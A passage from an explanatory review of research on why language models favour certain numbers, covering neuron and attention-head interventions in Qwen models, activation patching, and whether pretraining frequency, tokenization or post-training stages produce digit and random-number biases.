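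To test whether the late MLPs caused this, Huang and Liu *clamped* the MLP outputs of layers 34 and 35, holding them at their values from the edited run without any head replacement so that the new head outputs could not change them. The last column below is the difference between the two effects.

| MLP outputs held fixed | Effect of head 26 (nats) | Effect of the other 31 heads (nats) | Difference (nats) |
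|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.153 | 0.034 | 0.119 |
| Layer 34 | 0.088 | 0.062 | 0.026 |
| Layer 35 | 0.069 | 0.010 | 0.059 |
| Layers 34 and 35 | 0.033 | 0.031 | 0.0025 |

When both outputs were held fixed, the two replacements had almost the same effect. The late MLPs had therefore amplified head 26's contribution more than fourfold while barely changing the combined contribution of the other heads. Both replacements still restored 17 with the outputs fixed, but only by 0.003 and 0.001 nat.

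Because layer 35 is the last layer, Huang and Liu could calculate the final logits for the single-layer rows from stored vectors, without separate runs of the model. These rows show that the role of layer 34 varies. Holding it fixed weakens the effect of head 26 but strengthens that of the other heads. On a second prompt, whether layer 34 helped or hindered the other heads depended on whether layer 35 was free to respond.

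This is a problem for any method that labels a component based on its direct contribution to the logits. The replacements in layer 33 looked equally important by that measure, and perturbation probing had similarly shown nothing unusual about neuron 8172.

### A changed probability and an unchanged answer

If a decoder always picks the most likely token, its output doesn't reveal changes in probability that are too small to produce a tie. Huang and Liu repeated the edit on the prompt "Select a single integer from 1 through 30, inclusive," which they had not used to choose the neuron or the head. They also made the edit 5 per cent stronger. The table compares the three settings after the shared first digit.

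| Setting | Lead of 7 before the edit (nats) | Change (nats) | Lead after the edit (nats) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected prompt | 0.390 | −0.420 | −0.030 | 17 → 15 |
| Selected prompt, 5% stronger edit | 0.390 | −0.441 | −0.051 | 17 → 15 |
| New prompt, 5% stronger edit | 10.931 | −0.360 | 10.571 | 17 → 17 |

The changes are similar in size. On the new prompt, however, the model initially favoured 7 over 5 by odds of about 56,000 to 1, and the edit only reduced them to about 39,000 to 1. Head 26 still carried about 28 per cent of the influence, compared with 36 per cent on the selected prompt, but the model answered 17 in every version of the run.

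Near a tie, the outcome of a test can depend on the strength of the edit. Huang and Liu tried to bring back the answer 15 by restoring the edited outputs of layer 33's heads in a run with unedited stored values. The model answered 17 with the original edit, where the lead of 7 was +0.014 nat, and 15 with the 5 per cent stronger edit, where it was −0.005 nat.

Predicting the edit's effect has the same difficulty. Huang and Liu predicted the effect on each prompt from the typical effect on the other seventeen. For the selected prompt, the error was 89 per cent smaller than if they had assumed no change. But the prediction still put 17 ahead of 15 by 0.11 nat, so it missed the only prompt in the set whose answer switched. It gave the right answer for the other seventeen prompts, as would a rule that the answer never changes.

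To test whether the late-layer pattern would recur, Huang and Liu wrote twelve more prompts and fixed the neuron, the head and the dose in advance. A prompt qualified only if the unedited model answered 17, and only one did. On that prompt, clamping the two late MLPs reduced the difference between head 26 and the other heads from 0.147 to 0.010 nat, similar to the earlier result. The edit did not change the answer, because 7 started with a lead of 5.9 nats.

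Of the eleven rejected prompts, five led to 15, one each to 23, 25 and 5, and three to no number within 80 tokens. All twelve prompts asked for a whole number from 1 to 30, so the model's tendency to choose 17 depends heavily on how someone asks. It also depends on the chat format. On six questions with a fixed opening to the answer, the average probability of 17 was 0.28 with ordinary chat markup and 0.85 when Huang and Liu added an empty reasoning block. Ansari's figure of 0.98 for this model also comes from prompts with such a block.

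### Swapping in the neuron's natural values

Changing a neuron can change a model's answer even though the model may not normally use that neuron to decide it. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, propose testing whether a model uses an internal feature by giving the feature values it has on real inputs. In one of their cases, a feature in Gemma 2 2B tracks whether the model knows the person or thing in a question. Pushing the feature far beyond its usual range made the model decline to answer, but giving it values from real questions about unknown entities had little effect.

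Huang and Liu ran a similar test. They recorded neuron 8172's value when a prompt simply asked for a number and when it asked for every number to be equally likely, then swapped the values between the prompts. For Qwen3-8B they used that model's own selected neuron. They scored how far each swap moved the output towards the other prompt's distribution:

progress = 1 − (remaining divergence from the other distribution / original divergence)

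Progress is 1 for a perfect transfer and 0 for no movement. The two kinds of prompt produced very different distributions, with total variation distances of 0.65 to 0.71, but average progress in the three models was 0.009, 0.017 and 0.001. Changing an earlier number in the conversation gave similar results. Swapping the neuron's value transferred about a thousandth of that difference.

Swapping larger parts of the model scored much higher than swapping the neuron's value, so most of the relevant information was elsewhere in the model. In a comparison between ordinary requests and requests for a random number, swapping the neuron's value scored −0.06 in Qwen3-4B and −0.04 in Qwen3-8B, a slight movement in the wrong direction. Swapping the whole residual stream at layer 29 scored 0.42 and 0.35. When the prompts differed in an earlier number, swapping the stored keys and values for that number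 in every layer scored 0.75 and 0.90, although this test measured only what followed a fixed first digit.

Scores near 0 can understate a swap's effect because the measure is not proportional to changes in log-odds. In a two-answer example from Huang and Liu, a swap covers half the distance in log-odds but scores only 0.065. The averages also conceal larger effects in opposite directions, since between 7 and 13 per cent of the instruction swaps moved more than a tenth of the probability. Sixteen control neurons had comparably small effects, so weak transfer is not unique to the selected neuron.

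Patching between two prompts also cannot detect an effect that is the same in both. The swaps show that the neuron carries little of the difference between instructions, but they don't show how much it contributes to a preference that both prompts share.

For the range 1 to 30, zeroing neuron 8172 reduces 17's lead over 15 by a median of 1.47 nats. The median lead is 19.8 nats, so by this rough comparison, most of the lead on a typical prompt must come from elsewhere. Huang and Liu do not claim to have found the origin of the preference for 17 or a complete circuit that produces it. They also leave open which earlier components determine neuron 8172's value.

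## What training contributes to each bias

A language model begins training with random parameters, so if many models later share a preference for 1 over 8, or for 7 over 6, something in how developers built and trained them must have produced it. The three main candidates are how often numbers occur in pretraining text, how the tokenizer splits them, and *post-training*, the further training that turns a base model into a tuned one. The table shows what we would expect from each.

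| Candidate | How it could cause a bias | Wrong arithmetic answers | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number frequency | An unsure model falls back on common numbers | Too many 1s, even in base models | Mostly 1, other small numbers and round numbers |
| Tokenizer | Splitting changes the choices a model has to make | Different errors under different schemes | Different spread under different schemes |
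| Post-training | A few typical answers gain probability | A surplus that appears or grows after tuning | A narrow choice, mainly in tuned models |

### Common numbers and correct answers

The best-known evidence that number frequency matters concerns accuracy. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, whose training text is public. They counted every whole number of up to six digits in that text, then asked the model to add or multiply a number below 100 and a number from 1 to 50. For each task they calculated

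performance gap = accuracy on the most frequent tenth of first numbers − accuracy on the least frequent tenth

With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J answered 35.9 per cent of the multiplications correctly, and its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher on common numbers than on rare ones. For additions, accuracy was 88.2 per cent and the gap was 16.8 points. The rare numbers in this test were rare only by comparison, since even they occurred millions of times in the training text.

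The accuracy gap between common and rare numbers exaggerates the effect of frequency if common numbers are also easier to work with. Small and round numbers are common, and multiplying by 2 or 10 is easier than multiplying by 87. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and acknowledge that they may have missed such confounders. Their comparison of 24 and 23 is fairer because the two numbers are almost the same size. GPT-J was over 20 percentage points more accurate when multiplying 24, the more common number, but 24 also appears in more multiplication tables, which could also make it easier.

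The gap disappeared on one task, converting decades to years, where GPT-J reached 99.6 per cent accuracy with eight examples in the prompt. This conversion only requires adding a zero, so the model may have learned a rule that works for any number.

None of this directly shows a digit bias in answers, because the frequencies are those of numbers in the question. The two could still be connected. In the illustrative model described earlier, a constant offset towards 1 matters most when the evidence for the correct digit is weak. If rare numbers weaken that evidence, the surplus of 1s should be largest on questions containing rare numbers. Shao and colleagues could test this by sorting their benchmark questions by how often their numbers occur in Olmo-Mix-1124, the corpus whose digits they counted.

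Later research has found frequency effects in simpler tasks too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which attention heads that copy earlier text did worse on rare tokens, although copying works the same way for every token. This could cause copying errors in models that write numbers in chunks, since some three-digit chunks are much rarer than others. It is less likely to explain such errors in models that write one digit at a time, because all ten digits are common tokens.

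### Frequency stored in the output layer

A model could also learn an offset towards common tokens directly. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found one in GPT-2 and in BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. Just before GPT-2 computes its logits, it adds a learned vector, b, to the rescaled residual stream, h:

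logit of token i = (row i of the output matrix) · h + (row i of the output matrix) · b

The second term does not depend on the input, so it is a constant offset like the one in the illustrative model. In the smallest GPT-2, the term's rank correlation with word frequency was 0.78.

Kobayashi and colleagues measured the effect of b by removing it and comparing the model's average predictions with the word frequencies in its training text. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, where 0 is a perfect match.

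| GPT-2 version | Divergence with b | Divergence without b |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| Medium | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| Large | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| XL | 0.14 | 0.17 |

All four versions match the word frequencies equally well when intact, but the two largest match them almost as well without b, so they must store most of the frequency information elsewhere.

Kobayashi and colleagues also trained the smallest GPT-2 further on abstracts of machine-learning papers, which use a different mix of words. The offset's correlation with word frequency rose from 0.38 to 0.62 for the abstracts and fell from 0.78 to 0.73 for the original training text. This is unusually direct evidence that a model's offset follows its training data, though it comes from one small model and concerns words rather than digits.

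The vector b cannot explain the surplus of 1s in Llama models, because their final rescaling step has no such bias term, as Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. Any offset in these models must come from other components.

### Neurons that follow token frequency

Stolfo and colleagues studied Pythia 410M, a small open model with public training text. They found that when the model was less certain of the next token, its predictions were closer to the overall token frequencies. This tendency could be one reason models produce too many small digits in hard calculations.

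The group then looked for neurons that control how close the predictions are to those frequencies. They defined a direction in the logits from each token's frequency:

frequency direction for token i = log(frequency of token i) − average log frequency over the vocabulary

They fixed each neuron in the last layer at its average value and measured how the model's error changed, then repeated this while preventing the logits from moving along the frequency direction. A neuron whose effect shrank a great deal had been acting largely through token frequency. They found such *token frequency neurons* in Pythia 410M, Pythia 1B and the smallest GPT-2.

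Even a moderate push along the frequency direction could change which digit the model outputs. Suppose a neuron adds 0.2 times this direction to the logits. If 1 is 5.9 times as common as 8, as Benford's law predicts for first digits, the neuron raises the logit of 1 relative to that of 8 by 0.35 nat. If 1 is only 2.2 times as common, as it is among all the digits of three-digit numbers that follow the law, the increase is 0.16 nat. The size of the offset we should expect therefore depends on how closely the corpus matches Benford's law, and for which digits.

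However, the neuron that Stolfo and colleagues examined most closely suppressed common tokens and promoted rare ones when its value rose. This brought the model's predictions closer to the token frequencies, so they infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens even more often than they occur. A neuron that responds to frequency can therefore reduce the overprediction of common tokens, and removing it might make a bias towards 1 worse.

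Because the experiment used mean ablation, it would also miss an offset that never changes.

Research on rare tokens suggests that frequency effects may involve many neurons. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) describes neurons in the last MLP layer that have an unusually large effect on rare tokens and emerge in distinct phases during training. A follow-up, *Distributed Specialization* (2025), reports that these neurons are scattered through the network but tend to be active together. If the neurons that store digit frequencies are similarly scattered, pruning the few dozen most selective for 1 would remove only part of the bias toward 1. However, digits are not rare tokens, and neither paper measured digit bias.

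Each step in the frequency explanation of wrong arithmetic answers is plausible, but the evidence for each step comes from a different model. The corpus count comes from OLMo 2, the accuracy gap from GPT-J, the offset from GPT-2, and the fallback under uncertainty from Pythia. The 0.949 correlation between neuron scores and digit frequencies in a corpus adds little support because it is based on only ten data points.

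### What the tokenizer changes

How a tokenizer splits numbers clearly affects accuracy, as the addition tests by Singh and Strouse and by Baeumel and colleagues showed.

A tokenizer can also affect how many digits a single mistake gets wrong. A model that writes 578 one digit at a time can get the 5 wrong and still write the 7 and the 8 correctly, whereas a model that writes all three digits as one token can get them all wrong with one wrong choice. This difference doesn't necessarily change which wrong digits appear.

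The tokenizer probably doesn't explain the surplus of 1s. All six models that Shao and colleagues tested wrote too many 1s, including Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, which write numbers in chunks of digits. The bias therefore doesn't require a particular way of splitting numbers, although the splitting may affect its size.

The tokenizer may matter more for random numbers. The next table groups model lines by how their tokenizers split numbers, and it covers 14 of the 15 lines in Ansari's comparison of base and tuned models. The figures are median distances from a uniform distribution for the range 1 to 30, calculated from each model's results.

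| How the model splits numbers | Model lines | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunks of up to three digits (Llama 3, OLMo 2) | 4 | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| Single digits (Qwen, Gemma) | 10 | 0.23 | 0.92 |

The remaining line, SmolLM2, went from 0.15 to 0.26.

The digit-by-digit models are further from uniform than the chunking models, both before and after tuning. This may be because a uniform choice is harder for them. It requires the unequal token probabilities described earlier, whereas a chunking model can give thirty tokens equal logits.

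But the two groups also come mostly from different developers. Eight of the ten digit-by-digit lines are Qwen and three of the four chunking lines are Llama, so differences in training data could produce the same gap. Answers in the range 1 to 5 would help separate the two explanations, because each is a single digit under both schemes. If splitting causes the gap, the gap should shrink sharply in that range. Ansari has published the distributions, so anyone could check this without running a model.

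Tokenization may also determine whether a number can gain probability from longer numbers that contain it, as in the bias that Ranga found. A model that writes numbers digit by digit starts 175 with 1 and then 7, so training on 175 also trains the first two steps of 17. A model with a single token for 175 writes it in one step, without producing 17 first.

### Which stage of tuning narrows the choice

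The clearest evidence on random numbers comes from comparing versions of the same model. In all 15 model lines Ansari compared, the numbers became less uniform after tuning, but each comparison measures the combined effect of all post-training stages. West and Potts separated the stages using Tulu 3, an open training recipe applied to Llama 3.1.

Tulu 3 begins with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. *Preference training* then uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one. The full recipe then adds reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for generating good answers.

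West and Potts asked models for a number from 0 to 10. Of the tuned models, the supervised version gave answers closest to uniform. But all the tuned models, including that one, were roughly ten times as far from uniform as the base model, or more, by a measure based on squared differences from equal shares. Much of the narrowing therefore happened before preference training.

Their game experiments give exact figures for each stage. In hide and seek, the model chose one of seven hiding places, and an opponent searched the place the model was most likely to choose. In rock paper scissors, the opponent played the move that beats the model's most likely move. The opponent could see the model's probabilities, so the best defence in both games was to choose every option with equal probability. The table shows the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

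| Version of Llama 3.1 | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly even choice | 71.4 | 71.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Base | 33.8 | 51.0 | −21.6 | −15.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −18.2 | 6.2 | −25.4 | −21.3 |
| Then preference training | −50.0 | −30.2 | −34.9 | −34.0 |
| Then reinforcement learning | −55.2 | −33.6 | −40.1 | −33.6 |

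In hide and seek, supervised fine-tuning caused the largest drop, 52 points in the smaller model and 45 in the larger. In rock paper scissors, preference training caused a larger drop than fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning made little further difference in either game. Neither game involves choosing numbers, but the results suggest that no single stage is responsible for the narrowing.

### The typicality account

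Zhang and colleagues, who proposed verbalized sampling in 2025, offer an explanation for the effect of preference training. They argue that human raters tend to prefer familiar, typical text even when it is no better than the alternative. A model trained on their ratings then learns to favour answers that it already considered likely. In simplified form,

rating = true quality + α × log(probability before preference training)

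where α is the strength of the raters' liking for typical text. Preference training usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving too far from the earlier model. With that penalty, the best possible result of training is

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

If every valid number is an equally good answer, the only remaining effect is that the probabilities are raised to a power. Raising them to a power of 3 has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of one third, except that the change is built into the model.

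The idea that tuning sharpens a preference already present in the base model fits some models well. The base version of Qwen3-8B already favoured 17 in the range 1 to 30, with a probability of 19.9 per cent, and tuning raised it to 95.7 per cent. If tuning raised every base probability to the same power and rescaled the results to sum to one, that power would have to be at least 3.3 to produce this change.

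However, tuning often changes the order of the probabilities, which raising them to a power cannot do. In the base version of Gemma 3 4B, the most probable number was 5, at 6.0 per cent, while 17 had only 3.1 per cent. Any power above 1 would have increased 5's lead over 17, but the tuned model answers 17 almost every time. Tuning changed the most probable number in 12 of the 15 lines.

The same problem arises with round numbers. For six of Ansari's 16 base models, the most likely number between 1 and 100 was 10 or 50. Raising those models' probabilities to a high enough power would have made them give a round number nearly every time, yet the median tuned model gives multiples of 10 almost no probability.

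If tuning only raised the probabilities to a power, a higher temperature should reverse the effect, at least for one-token answers. West and Potts raised the temperature of each tuned 8B model until its next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's. The tuned models' numbers were still further from uniform than the base models', because much of the added randomness went to tokens that were not valid answers.

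These tests do not quite match the typicality account, which concerns the change in a model from just before preference training to just after it. Both studies instead compare the original base model with a tuned one, and they prompt the two differently. Supervised fine-tuning could have changed the favourite, and preference training could then have strengthened the new one. Applying Ansari's method to the successive Tulu 3 versions would show whether this happens.

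The evidence on raters is also indirect for numbers. West and Potts collected 720 comparisons of short poems and found that people tended to prefer poems that others had rated pleasant, with an average rank correlation of 0.34. The correlation with originality was −0.08. This is consistent with a dislike of unusual text, but a pleasant poem is not necessarily a typical one. Raters are unlikely to have compared many pairs of random numbers, so a model would have to carry the preference over from other kinds of answer.

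Supervised fine-tuning could change a model's favourite number in a simpler way. If the fine-tuning examples include only five requests for a random number, and three of the answers are 42, the model could learn to answer 42 whatever the base model preferred. Different developers use different examples, which would explain why favourites vary between models. If some developers use answers written by other chatbots, favourites could also pass from one model to another. This is speculation, but it predicts that a tuned model's favourites should match the answers in its fine-tuning data.

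Ansari suggests that post-training data may reflect people's habits in choosing numbers, but says that nobody can test this because no developer of the models in the study has published such data. That appears to be wrong for OLMo 2, because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, releases both its post-training data and its pretraining corpus. Searching the post-training data for requests for random numbers would be a simple first test.

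### Which text supplies the frequencies

A number's frequency across all text is a poor predictor of how often a model will pick it when asked for a random number. A model that chose from 1 to 30 in proportion to the frequencies that Cacioli found in web pages would pick 1 about 17 per cent of the time and 17 about 2 per cent of the time. The base models in Ansari's study typically gave 1 a probability of about 1 per cent. They also gave round numbers about the share they would get if all numbers were equally likely, although round numbers are unusually common in text.

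Frequency could still be a cause, because a language model learns which words are likely *in a given context*. For the prompt "pick a random number", the relevant frequency is how often each number follows similar phrases in puzzles, forum posts, programming examples and articles about psychology. Most people who write down a supposedly random number between 1 and 10 avoid the ends of the range, and many choose 7.

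Several results fit this narrower version of the account. Most base models already favour 7 between 1 and 10, and all 16 lean towards odd numbers between 1 and 100. The favourites that Coronado-Blázquez found also change with the language of the prompt, as they might if people choose or discuss random numbers differently in different languages.

People seem to avoid round numbers when asked for a random number, but base models do not, so something in post-training must teach models that habit or bring it out.

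The prompt may also explain part of the base models' behaviour. Ansari showed them two solved examples, one with the answer 4 from the range 1 to 7 and the other with the answer 9 from the range 1 to 12. Neither answer is an endpoint, so the examples may have made the models less likely to choose endpoints. Repeating the measurement with examples whose answers are sometimes the lowest or highest number in the range would test this.

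Explaining a model's favourite number by its training data requires counting how often each number appears in relevant text, because someone who chooses that text after seeing the favourite could explain any number. Researchers could search Olmo-Mix-1124 for phrases such as "random number between 1 and 10", tabulate the answers that follow, and compare them with the probabilities that OLMo 2's base version assigns. They should also count how often people mention a number as a typical random choice, since training on a sentence mocking 7 as too popular still teaches the model to connect 7 with the phrase.

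For arithmetic, it matters less which texts we count digits in, because small leading digits, especially 1, are more common both in web pages and in the textbook answers that Slepkov and colleagues examined. This agreement makes frequency a more convincing explanation for the surplus of small digits than for the preference for 17 or 42, but it also makes it harder to tell which texts the model learned the bias from.

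### Experiments that would change the training

No published study appears to have changed how often each digit occurs in pretraining text and then measured the digits in a model's wrong answers. The abstract of *Benford's Curse* describes its pruning results as causal evidence that digit bias from pretraining can affect a model's behaviour, but Shao and colleagues accept that they have not shown a causal link to the training data. Researchers have so far inferred the origin of both biases from correlations and comparisons of finished models.

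A direct experiment would train several small models on the same text but with different prices, populations and dates, so that small digits are common in the first version, all digits are equally common in the second, and large digits are common in the third. The arithmetic examples would have to stay unchanged, or the models would learn false sums. If digit frequency causes the surplus of small digits in wrong answers, the third model's wrong answers should contain too many 8s and 9s. Fu and colleagues have already trained models on text with randomly replaced numbers, so the method is feasible, but they studied how the models represented numbers, not which digits the models wrote by mistake.

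Versions of a model saved during pretraining can provide evidence with less compute. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) finds that models learn frequent tokens earlier than rare ones. If an offset towards common digits also forms early, the surplus of 1s should be large before a model can do arithmetic and shrink as its calculations improve. Measuring accuracy and digit counts in each saved version would test this. It would not prove that frequency causes the surplus, because many other things change during training.

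The most informative experiment on random numbers would be to repeat supervised fine-tuning with every request for an arbitrary number removed from the examples, or with the answers to those requests replaced by evenly distributed numbers. If the model no longer favours one number, those examples were the source of the preference. If it still does, its answers must have narrowed because of training on other tasks, most of which have a single best answer.

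Fine-tuning a finished model towards uniform choice can show whether its preference for certain numbers is easy to remove and whether the improvement carries over to new ranges. Removing the preference doesn't identify its source, because further training could remove it whether it came from web text, the tokenizer or a handful of example answers.
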